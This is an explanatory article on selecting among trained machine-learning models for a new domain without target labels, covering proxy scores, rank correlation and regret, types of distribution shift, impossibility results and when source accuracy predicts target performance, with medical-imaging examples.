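# Choosing among trained models for a new domain without labelled data from it

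## The task and how a ranking is judged

Unsupervised model selection is the problem of picking, from several trained machine-learning models, the one that will do best on unlabelled data. A label is the right answer for an input, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray, or the cell type for a microscope image. The person choosing has a *candidate pool*, a fixed set of trained models that all do the same job. They also have labelled inputs from a *source domain*, usually the setting in which the models were built, and unlabelled inputs from a *target domain*, the new setting where they will use the chosen model.

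With target labels the job would be easy: run every candidate on a labelled sample, count the errors, keep the winner. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* writes the aim as

$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g \in G_m} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\,\ell(g(x), y),$$

where $G_m$ is the pool of $m$ candidates, $q$ is the distribution of target inputs and $\ell$ is a loss that penalises errors. The trouble sits in $y$, the true label, which is missing for every target input. So people compute a *proxy score* for each candidate, some number that needs no target labels, and take the candidate with the best score. The model they would have taken with the labels in hand is the *oracle choice*.

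Even a perfect ranking only identifies the best candidate, which may still not be good enough to use. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) compared 15 image encoders, each with a simple classifier trained on white-blood-cell images from one collection. On that collection, every candidate scored at least 0.98 on macro-F1, a measure that averages over the cell types and runs from 0 to 1. On a collection made with other equipment, the best of the 15, which a perfect selection method would have chosen, scored 0.450.

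### Where the choice arises

One common case is a hospital choosing among published models. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, simulate this with six public models that can detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They use labelled X-rays from three existing collections, and a fourth collection, from another institution, stands in for the new hospital. Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, count more than 2.7 million models on the repository Hugging Face, and note that biologists can also find several models for one task in specialised collections and public competitions. Their version of the problem is harder in one respect, because a user of such a repository often has no source data.

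Developers also have to choose among models after *unsupervised domain adaptation* (UDA), which trains a model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adapt}}$, where the first term penalises wrong answers on source inputs and the second penalises differences between the model's internal representations of the two domains. The weight $\lambda$ is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer fixes before training starts. Different values of $\lambda$ produce different models, and a single training run also produces several, because developers save snapshots (checkpoints) along the way. In ordinary training, developers use a labelled validation set to choose which snapshot to keep. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) explains that UDA has no such set because the target has no labels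 to compute accuracy with and the source does not represent the target.

These pools can be large. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, used ten UDA algorithms, three values of $\lambda$ and 50 checkpoints per run, which gave roughly 16,500 configurations over eleven medical transfers. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, built a collection of a million checkpoints. ("Validator" is the UDA term for a proxy score.) They also note that most earlier UDA papers had used target labels to pick checkpoints. The accuracies in those papers are therefore those of the oracle choice, and a user without labels should expect lower accuracy.

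### What can differ between source and target

Source accuracy would be an adequate proxy score if the two domains were alike, but they can differ in three basic ways.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. If $p$ is the source distribution and $q$ is the target distribution, then $p(x) \neq q(x)$ while $p(y \mid x) = q(y \mid x)$. For example, if the new hospital treats older patients, X-rays of elderly chests become more common, but an X-ray of a given appearance is as likely to mean pneumonia as before.

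Under *label shift*, each class's share of the population, its *class prior* $p(y)$, changes, but the appearance of each class, $p(x \mid y)$, does not. For example, a clinic sees more pneumonia in the influenza season, but the pneumonia looks the same as it did in summer. Sharma and Tapadiva produced label shift by drawing from the same target images in new proportions. In one version, each of five cell types made up 20%. In another, neutrophils made up 62% and basophils 1%, which is closer to real blood.

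*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and label. The new hospital's radiologists may apply a stricter definition of pneumonia, so an X-ray labelled positive at the old hospital would be labelled negative at the new one. This can happen without any change in the images, so unlabelled images cannot reveal it.

Label shift also changes $p(y \mid x)$, by Bayes' rule, so an ambiguous shadow is more likely to be harmless where disease is rare. Real moves between hospitals tend to mix the kinds of shift, and researchers seldom check which one they have. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested models on artificially degraded photographs. They state that they use "covariate shift" to describe how they altered the images, and that they did not verify that $p(y \mid x)$ stayed fixed.

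A shift can also spoil a model's *calibration*, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 90% of the images it labels with 90% confidence. Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. If models stayed calibrated on the target, selection by accuracy would be nearly solved, because a calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy and can be computed without labels. In the blood-cell study, the error averaged 0.004 on the source and 0.35 on the targets, where the models were overconfident. Even pure covariate shift can spoil calibration. A model may be overconfident on rare images and underconfident on common ones, so that the errors offset each other on the source but no longer do once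 the rare images become common.

### Three models and 1,000 images

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 unlabelled target images and must choose among models A, B and C. Of these images, 100 show disease and 900 do not, but the hospital does not know this. Half of the source images show disease. Each model's accuracy within each class is the same on source and target images, as under label shift.

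| Model | Diseased found (of 100) | Healthy cleared (of 900) | Target accuracy | Target balanced accuracy | Source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 870 | 0.95 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| B | 90 | 560 | 0.65 | 0.761 | 0.761 |
| C | 0 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A labels 110 images as diseased, and B labels 430, including all 110 of A's. C labels every image as healthy. It is a *collapsed model*, one that gives nearly the same output for every input. Balanced accuracy is the fraction of images labelled correctly in each class, averaged over the two classes, so for A it is (0.800 + 0.967)/2.

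The order is A, C, B by accuracy and A, B, C by balanced accuracy. C never detects the disease, but it comes second by accuracy because nine in ten images are healthy. B comes first if the hospital cares only about missing as few patients with the disease as possible.

The rankings differ because each metric weights a missed patient differently relative to a false alarm. Let one missed patient count as much as $k$ false alarms. A misses 20 patients and raises 30 false alarms, for a penalty of $20k + 30$; B's penalty is $10k + 340$ and C's is $100k$. Plain accuracy sets $k = 1$. Balanced accuracy, with these class sizes, amounts to $k = 9$. B ranks above C once $k$ exceeds about 3.8, but above A only when $k$ exceeds 31. The best model therefore depends on the metric, and a proxy score that tracks one metric faithfully may order the pool wrongly for another.

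Published tests use different metrics. Xiong and colleagues use balanced accuracy, while Sharma and Tapadiva use macro-F1. Larrea and colleagues use AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn healthy one. AUC does not depend on the model's cut-off. Nakai and colleagues look for the model with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the degraded images, but they warn that this can favor a model that is worse on both. For example, it would favor a model with accuracy of 0.70 in training and 0.65 on the degraded images, a gap of 0.05, over one with 0.99 and 0.85, a gap of 0.14.

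### Correlation and regret

Most papers on the subject report a rank correlation. Spearman's version compares each model's place in the proxy order with its place in the true order. With $n$ models, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two places of model $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. When source performance is the proxy, this correlation is called *rank transfer*. In the invented case, source accuracy ranks the models A, B, C and target accuracy ranks them A, C, B. The places differ by 0, 1 and 1, so $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. Although this value looks poor, the hospital still picks A, the most accurate model on the target domain.

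A ranking can also correlate well with accuracy and still put a bad model first, which is the more dangerous case. Musgrave and colleagues describe hypothetical scores that follow accuracy perfectly, except that the highest score belongs to a model with 0% accuracy. Only the top model gets used, so the scores are worthless, but the correlation can still be high. If the worst of $n$ models is ranked first and the others stay in their true order, one model is $n-1$ places off and the others are one place off each. The squared differences add up to $n(n-1)$, so $\rho = 1 - 6/(n+1)$. This is 0.71 for a pool of 20 models and 0.94 for a pool of 100. Most papers would present 0.94 as a good result, even though the method chose the worst model available.

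Rank correlation is coarse in small pools. Larrea and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.943 over six models, a value that means exactly one swap between neighbours. The value is the same whether the swap is at the bottom of the list, where it doesn't affect which model is chosen, or between first and second place, where it does. In their study, the swap was among the intermediate models. The blood-cell study shows the same ambiguity. Rank transfer onto the Raabin collection was 0.43 from each of two source collections, but only one source's leading encoder stayed in first place on Raabin.

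Musgrave and colleagues address this with a weighted Spearman correlation. Each checkpoint's weight grows with the square of its rank by proxy score or by true accuracy, whichever is higher, so errors near the top count for more. For one proxy score, on a transfer from artworks to photographs of household objects, the plain correlation was 0.585 but the weighted one was 0.0, because the checkpoints with the highest scores were the least accurate.

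A more direct remedy is to measure what the choice cost. *Selection regret* is the target performance of the oracle choice minus that of the chosen model:

$$\text{regret} = P(m^{*}) - P(\hat m),$$

with $P$ for the chosen metric, $m^{*}$ for the oracle choice and $\hat m$ for the model that the proxy score put first. It is in the units of the metric, and zero means that the method found the best model or one equal to it. Going by accuracy, a hospital that picks C over A loses 0.05, and one that picks B loses 0.30. Going by balanced accuracy the losses are 0.383 for C and 0.122 for B. *Worst-case selection* means choosing the model that performs worst on the target in the whole pool, and here the metric decides again which mistake deserves the name: picking B under accuracy, picking C under balanced accuracy.

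Regret can also mislead, because every method, including random choice, has low regret when the models in the pool are nearly equal. To account for this, Nakai and colleagues divide regret by the difference between the best and worst models in the pool, so 0 means the best model was chosen and 1 means the worst. They also report random choice alongside the other methods. On their degraded photographs, random choice averaged 0.394, picking the model with the best accuracy on clean held-out images averaged 0.178, and picking by loss on the same images averaged 0.435, which is worse than chance. They call these results exploratory, and their target was the accuracy gap, which has the drawback described above, but a correlation does not provide this comparison with chance.

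The oracle choice's measured accuracy can also be too high. In one of the transfers that Xiong and colleagues studied, between two collections of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, the oracle choice reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2%, and the best of their 13 validators for that transfer found a checkpoint with 85.7%, a regret of 7.5 points. Some of that regret is probably due to luck. The oracle choice was the maximum over some 1,350 checkpoints, the target collection held 391 people, and the highest of so many noisy measurements will usually exceed what the same checkpoint would achieve on new patients.

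All of these measures need target labels. Researchers can compute them on a benchmark by hiding the labels during selection and using them afterwards, but the hospital cannot. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn et al., 2025) makes the same point about its own regret figures.

### Predicting accuracy is a different task from ordering models

Papers on "evaluation without labels" mix two tasks. In one, the researcher runs a single model on many test sets and checks whether a score tracks its accuracy across them. In the other, the researcher uses the score to rank many models on one test set. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, call these dataset-centric and model-centric evaluation. Choosing a model is the model-centric task, but much of the older evidence concerns the dataset-centric one.

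Average confidence can track each model's accuracy across test sets and still rank the models incorrectly. Suppose model X's average confidence always exceeds its accuracy by 0.20, and model Y's by 0.02. For each model, confidence then tracks accuracy perfectly. But on a target domain where X is right 70% of the time and Y 80%, X's average confidence is 0.90 and Y's is 0.82, so ranking by confidence picks the worse model. A constant bias doesn't affect comparisons of one model across test sets, but differences in bias between models can change their ranking.

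Deng and colleagues tested 12 scores on both tasks. One was marginal entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over the classes. In the dataset-centric task, it explained on average 91% of the variation in accuracy. In the model-centric task, its Spearman correlation with accuracy averaged 0.529, but was −0.415 on a set of wildlife photographs with very uneven classes, where it tended to rank weaker models higher. Average thresholded confidence explained 89% of the variation in the first task. In the second, its correlation averaged 0.760 but was only 0.111 for 45 models that detect tumours in tissue slides. The strongest of the 12 scores did well on both tasks, with 98% and 0.883. The two tasks use different statistics and partly different data, so the size of the drop between them means little. But the results do show that a score can be excellent at the dataset-centric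 task and still correlate negatively with accuracy in the model-centric one.

A score that ranks models correctly also need not estimate how well they perform. Talks and colleagues require only that their score put the models in the right order, so they don't have to calibrate it to match any performance figure. As a result, such a score can't distinguish a pool of good models from a pool of bad ones. Accurate estimates for every candidate would show both their order and how well they perform, but the estimates would have to be very accurate. An error of 0.03 in each estimate is tolerable when deciding whether a model is fit for use, but it can reverse the order of two candidates that lie 0.02 apart.

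## What unlabelled data can and cannot settle

A hospital can compare two candidate models without estimating the accuracy of either, because only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. The hospital can find those images with unlabelled data, but to tell from that data which model is right about them, it has to assume something about how the target domain relates to the source domain. It needs to decide which assumption it can defend before choosing a proxy score.

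### The disagreement identity

Take two models $f$ and $g$. Their *disagreement set* is the set of target inputs to which they give different labels. Let $d$ be its share of all target inputs, and let $a_f$ and $a_g$ be the two models' accuracies within it. On the remaining inputs the models give identical answers, so they have the same accuracy there, $c$. Then

$$\text{acc}(f) = (1-d)\,c + d\,a_f, \qquad \text{acc}(g) = (1-d)\,c + d\,a_g,$$

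and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{acc}(f) - \text{acc}(g) = d\,(a_f - a_g).$$

The unknown $c$ has dropped out, so labels for the agreed inputs cannot change the difference, however many of them the hospital collects.

In the three-model example, A and B disagree on 320 of the 1,000 images, and B calls all 320 diseased. Only 10 of them are, so A is right on 310 and B on 10. The accuracy gap is 0.32 × (0.969 − 0.031) = 0.30, which matches the difference between their overall accuracies of 0.95 and 0.65.

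The disagreement rate $d$ between two models gives two bounds that need no labels. First, their accuracies differ by at most $d$. A and C disagree on 110 images, so picking the wrong one lowers accuracy by at most 0.11. Second, at least one model is wrong wherever the two disagree, so their error rates add up to at least $d$. A and B therefore cannot both be more than 84% accurate. Disagreement can thus show that some models in a pool are poor, but models that agree may be making the same mistakes, so agreement can't show that the pool is good.

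The identity extends to any penalty that adds up image by image with fixed weights. Balanced accuracy also requires the class sizes, because they set the weights. F1 is harder because the agreed items affect it in a way that does not cancel. It is twice the number of correctly flagged items, divided by the number flagged plus the number truly positive. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of them positive. Two classifiers disagree on three items, which the first calls positive and the second negative, and one of the three is positive. The second classifier is more accurate by 0.1 whatever the other labels are. If both also flag three of the seven agreed items and all three are truly positive, the second leads on F1 by 0.86 to 0.80. If only two are, the first leads by 0.60 to 0.57.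 *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) reports a similar limit for comparisons by worst-group error, where the agreed inputs help determine each model's error in each group.

### The same images, the opposite winner

If the label of every image in the disagreement set of A and B were swapped, with the 1,000 images and all the models' outputs unchanged, A would be right on 10 of those images and B on 310. Both would still be right on 640 of the other 680 images. A's accuracy would fall to 0.65 and B's would rise to 0.95.

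Everything that goes into a proxy score (the source data, the target images and the models' confidences) is the same in both cases. Any score therefore ranks A and B the same way in both, and in one of them the hospital ends up with a model that is worse by 0.30. (With more than two classes, wherever one model's answer is the true label, the swap makes the other model's answer the true label instead.) More unlabelled X-rays would not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point for a related problem: a larger unlabelled sample describes the inputs more precisely but doesn't reveal which of the compatible labellings is true.

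The swapped labels are plausible. They raise the number of diseased images from 100 to 400, as a concept shift could if the new hospital's radiologists counted faint shadows as disease.

### What the published theorems prove

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that, even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution $p(x,y)$ and the target input distribution $q(x)$, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible $q(y \mid x)$. If only one is possible, the accuracy can be calculated from it and $q(x)$. If two are possible, Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that predicts "negative" wherever the first makes a positive label more likely than the second does, and "positive" wherever the first makes it less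 likely. This classifier has a higher error under the first $q(y \mid x)$ than under the second, and its accuracy cannot be determined because the data fit both.

The proof constructs the classifier after finding the ambiguity, so the theorem guarantees only that some classifier's accuracy is undetermined. The accuracy of a particular hospital's candidates may still be determinable. The theorem also concerns accuracy, and ranking models can require less information than estimating their accuracy. If the only doubt is about the labels of images on which A and B agree, their ranking is settled even though neither accuracy is. The ranking is open only if there is enough doubt about the labels of images on which they disagree, which is where the swap was made.

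*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) covers any procedure that takes labelled source data and unlabelled target data and returns a classifier. Choosing a classifier from a fixed pool is a special case. The paper examines three assumptions: covariate shift, similar input distributions in the two domains, and a single classifier in the class under consideration that has low error on both. Covariate shift with only one of the other two is not enough to guarantee low error on the target. For every procedure and all sample sizes, some labelling of the target gives the returned classifier an error of at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/2.

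In one of their constructions, the source inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny number, all labelled negative, and the target inputs are the even multiples in between. The two sets look nearly identical but share no inputs, so covariate shift holds however the target is labelled. The target labels could be all negative or all positive, and any classifier's error rates in those two cases add up to 1. If the candidates are "always negative" and "always positive", choosing by source accuracy gives the first, which may be wrong on every target input.

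Ben-David and colleagues also recall an earlier result that domain adaptation can succeed if the source and target inputs are similar and some single classifier does well on both domains. The covariate shift assumption is then unnecessary. But whether such a classifier exists depends on the target labels.

Both papers prove that failures exist. Neither measures how often they occur.

### Which assumptions help, and which can be tested

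Under covariate shift, the hospital can learn from source data how often images of a given appearance are positive, then average those rates over the target images. This requires overlap, meaning that every kind of target image also occurs in the source. A tiny amount of overlap is not enough, because Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples would still hold if the missing points made up a minute share of the source. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, therefore assume a fixed limit on how much more common any input can be in the target than in the source. Together with covariate shift, this assumption identifies the target error of any fixed model if the source is fully labelled. If only some source patients have labels, such as those whom a doctor sent for a test, Ulichney and Coston need further assumptions about who was selected.

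Identification does not determine how much data one needs. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though most of the samples can be unlabelled.

The hospital can partly check overlap by looking for target images unlike any in the source. It cannot check the covariate shift assumption, which Ulichney and Coston list as not directly testable. The same X-ray will hardly ever occur in both samples, so any labelling is consistent with the assumption, as Ben-David and colleagues observe.

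Label shift is more plausible where the classes produce the inputs, as diseases produce symptoms. *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) gives the example of deaths in hospital and in the community: the causes differ in frequency, but a given cause probably produces similar symptoms in both places. If so, a model's error rates within each class carry over from the source. In the three-model example, A flags 80% of diseased and 3.3% of healthy source images, and 11% of the target images. If $\pi$ is the share of diseased target images, then

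$$0.800\,\pi + 0.033\,(1-\pi) = 0.110,$$

so $\pi = 0.10$. Combining this with each model's error rates gives target accuracies of 0.95, 0.65 and 0.90 for A, B and C, all correct. The equation has a solution only if the model flags the two classes at different rates. C flags neither, so its outputs say nothing about $\pi$. With more classes, the corresponding condition is that the matrix of error rates be invertible.

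Unlabelled data can provide evidence against label shift. A's and B's rates both give $\pi = 0.10$. If B's had given 0.30, either the assumption would have been false or the samples too small. But agreement does not establish label shift, because after the swap both models still give 0.10 while the true share is 0.40.

Assuming covariate shift gives different accuracy estimates from the same data. The images fall into three groups: those that both A and B flag, those that only B flags, and those that neither flags. On the source, 96%, 22.5% and 13.8% of the images in these groups are diseased. If those shares hold on the target, the accuracies are 0.84 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.74 for C. The ranking is unchanged, but A's estimated accuracy is about ten points lower. A hospital that cannot choose between the two assumptions could still pick A, but it would not know whether A is good enough.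 Garg and colleagues prove the general point with a two-class example in which the data fit both kinds of shift, but every classifier's error depends on which one occurred.

A third group of assumptions concerns the models' outputs. One is that every candidate stays calibrated on the target. Garg and colleagues' average thresholded confidence relies on a confidence cut-off from the source remaining valid on the target. They prove that it does in an artificial problem with one reliable and one misleading feature, and that the method overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature's range shrinks on the target. Talks and colleagues make an assumption closer to ranking, that models which transfer well keep target inputs further from their decision boundaries, so small perturbations change fewer predictions.

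The bounds from the disagreement identity can partly test whether the models' confidence is accurate. If A and B both had an average confidence of 0.90, their implied error rates would add up to 0.20. But they disagree on 32% of the images, so their actual error rates must add up to at least 0.32, and at least one model would have to be overconfident.

| Assumption | What it settles | What unlabelled data can test | What they cannot test |
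|---|---|---|---|
| None | The largest possible accuracy gap between two models, and the smallest possible sum of their errors | Nothing to test | Nothing to test |
| Covariate shift with overlapping inputs | Accuracy and order | Whether target inputs resemble source inputs | Whether similar inputs still have the same labels |
| Label shift with invertible error rates | Class priors, and from them accuracy and order | Whether different models imply the same class priors | Whether each class still looks the same |
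| Confidence or agreement tracks accuracy | Order, and sometimes accuracy | Whether the implied accuracies conflict with the disagreement rates | Whether the tracking holds on the target |

### Equal on the source, different on the target

High accuracy on source data is weak evidence that a model will do well elsewhere, so it does little to make these assumptions less important. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why. It calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out source data. Those models may rely on different features of the input, and the source data give no basis for choosing among them.

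In one study, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the accuracies on pixelated images are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 models would be about ten points apart, though even the best would classify these images poorly. The models' accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably indicate which would do better on pixelated ones.

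The effect also occurs on data that has not been artificially damaged. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, varying which of several near-interchangeable genetic variants each one used. The Spearman correlation between the predictors' performance on British people and on non-British people was 0.135. They also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random initialisation of the last training stage. The models' AUC varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. Two of the models had almost the same calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

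The models in each of these pools had equal source accuracy by design, which keeps rank transfer low. A source ranking is more informative when candidates differ widely in source accuracy. Models can also disagree often and still have similar accuracy. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs of the 50 classifiers disagreed on 51% of the images. The disagreement bound would have allowed an accuracy gap of up to 51 points, but the standard deviation of the classifiers' accuracy was only 0.2 points.

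When candidates make different predictions, unlabelled data may not help to choose between them. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a problem with two features in which no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can show which feature a classifier should use, because the two possible versions of the problem differ only in the target's labels.

### Real shifts are not adversarial

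The obvious reply is that nobody chooses the labels of X-rays to make a proxy score fail. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, turn this reply into an explicit assumption. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and to disagree with it as often as possible on target inputs. The critic is restricted to simple functions of features that a network learned from source data. They then assume that the true labels are no worse for the model than the critic's labels. With $\text{dis}_S$ and $\text{dis}_T$ for the measured disagreement between model $f$ and critic $h$ on source and target, the bound is

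$$\text{err}_T(f) \le \text{err}_S(f) + \text{dis}_T(f,h) - \text{dis}_S(f,h) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}},$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the sample sizes and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. With 1,000 images from each domain and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term alone is 0.087.

The bound held in almost all of their tests, including some where accuracy fell by as much as 70%. The exceptions all involved one type of learned representation, which they had expected to cause trouble. This is good evidence that the worst cases in the theorems are rare in image benchmarks, and it helps in judging whether a model is good enough. It helps less with ranking models, because a model whose error is at most 0.30 may still be better than one whose error is at most 0.25.

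Estimators that don't state such an assumption have a more mixed record. In tests by Garg and colleagues, average thresholded confidence was usually within six percentage points of the true accuracy. On targets made up of subtypes absent from the source, such as new kinds of animal within a familiar category, its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across datasets. Rosenfeld and Garg found that three earlier estimators usually overestimated accuracy, and by more as the true accuracy fell. They add that anyone who relies on an estimator because it worked in past experiments implicitly assumes that the next shift will resemble the earlier ones.

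Selection also weakens the reply. Even if the labels were not chosen to make any model fail, the hospital chooses the model because its score is high. A score can be high because the model is good or because the score overrates it. An assumption that holds for most candidates can therefore fail for the selected model, and there are many more chances for this to happen in a pool of thousands of checkpoints than in a pool of six.

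## Ranking by labelled source data

The simplest proxy score is a model's performance on labelled source data that it did not see in training. A hospital runs every candidate on the held-out images and keeps the model with the fewest errors. This takes little work and uses real labels, so any other ranking method has to outperform it to be worth using.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a training algorithm for unseen domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing among the models it produces. The paper compared carefully implemented algorithms on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, which minimises the average error on source data, matched the state of the art on all of them.

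### When the source order carries over

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence for the baseline in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on source and target test sets. They then plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. They rescaled both axes with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns an accuracy of 0.50 into 0, 0.84 into about 1 and 0.977 into about 2.

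In most of the plots, the points lay close to a rising straight line. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and a second collection that other researchers had assembled in the same way, the line explained 99.7% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.997$) across 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4% across 162 models. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training length or amount of source data moved it along the line but not off it.

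If the line rises, the models rank in the same order on target data as on source data, apart from scatter around the line. The hospital can therefore rank the candidates knowing only that the slope is positive. To judge whether the best candidate is good enough, it needs the values of the slope and intercept. Estimating them takes target labels for at least some models or, in some cases, the rate at which models agree with each other.

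Miller and colleagues also give a simple setting in which the line must appear. Two classes are equally common, and the inputs of each form a round Gaussian cloud. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their width by $\gamma$, and it also pushes the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier, with high probability,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S),$$

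and the error of the approximation shrinks as the number of input dimensions grows. If $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, models with source accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90 have target accuracies of about 0.875 and 0.815, so both get worse and the order stays. The proof requires the direction of the push to be independent of the models. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction hardly affects the features that any one classifier uses. A shift that happens to hit the features on which some candidates depend more than others has no such guarantee.

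### Where it breaks or reverses

The same paper reports exceptions. When Miller and colleagues added plain Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, which fits their theory. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models first trained on a large general collection followed a different line from models trained from scratch. In a mixed pool, a candidate on the higher line can therefore beat one on the lower line on the new domain, even if the latter has better source accuracy.

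Their most worrying case for a hospital is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, in which the target images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% source accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's images. Choosing among those models by source accuracy could therefore yield one up to 45 percentage points less accurate there than the best. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) narrowed this range but did not eliminate it.

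On the same tissue images, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that models with higher source accuracy often had lower target accuracy. They took ten networks that differed in random seed and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes over the data. Among the versions of a single network, target accuracy usually fell as source accuracy rose. The range of source accuracies was narrow, and the pattern became obvious only after they added models deliberately trained to use different features. The inverse trend was no longer visible when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions retrained for ten passes.

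An inverse trend can arise when a feature helps on the source but misleads on the target. Suppose one model recognises animals by shape and is right on 90% of images in both domains, while another relies on the background and is right on 95% of source images but 30% of target images. Ranking by source accuracy then puts the worse model for the target first, and a model that combines the two cues will fall between them on both source and target accuracy. Teney and colleagues found inverse trends, of varying strength, on four of five further datasets. On two of these, the snapshot with the best source accuracy in a training run clearly did not have the best target accuracy. This is a problem for UDA, where much of the pool consists of snapshots. However, some of the Camelyon17 models were diverse by design, so the study is better evidence that reversals happen on real data than that they are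 common in ordinary pools.

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the order. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on a dataset of satellite images in which the region of the world is correlated with the label. With clean labels, source and target accuracy rose together. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained until the models reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones, the correlation between source and target accuracy became negative. It stayed positive but was weaker among models that did not fit the noisy labels completely, for example because training stopped early. An experiment with coloured handwritten digits showed the same contrast between low and high label noise.

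Sanyal and colleagues explain this with *nuisance features*, which are features irrelevant to the task. A network can fit a mislabelled image only by using some irrelevant detail of it. The resulting weights may do little harm on other source images, but when a shift changes many irrelevant details at once, the effects can add up to a wrong answer. For linear classifiers, their theorem gives a lower bound on the chance of such errors. For example, a classifier might put a weight of size 1 on each of $k$ nuisance features, and the shift might move each feature by 0.5 on average in the harmful direction, with a spread of 1. If the classifier's score for correctly recognised positive inputs is never above 20, each of these inputs has at least a 22% chance of becoming an error when $k = 50$, and at least a 98.9% chance when $k = 100$. In their simulations, more training data always raised source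 accuracy, but with noisy labels it lowered target accuracy, because a larger dataset at the same noise rate contains more wrong labels to memorise.

A noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, and the researchers also needed a shortcut such as region or colour to produce the effect. Still, a candidate that reproduces 100% of training labels known to contain errors is a warning sign. A developer can check for this, but a hospital that downloads a finished model usually can't.

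Two papers question whether the benchmarks that show straight lines are representative. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that many popular target sets contain no shift that turns a helpful shortcut into a harmful one. If so, the lines are poor evidence about a hospital where such a shift does occur. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues find in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) that the line often results from pooling different kinds of target examples. Their method, OODSelect, searches the labelled target data for coherent subsets on which the positive relation fails. An MIT EECS article about this work, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that chest X-ray models with better overall performance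 did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest).

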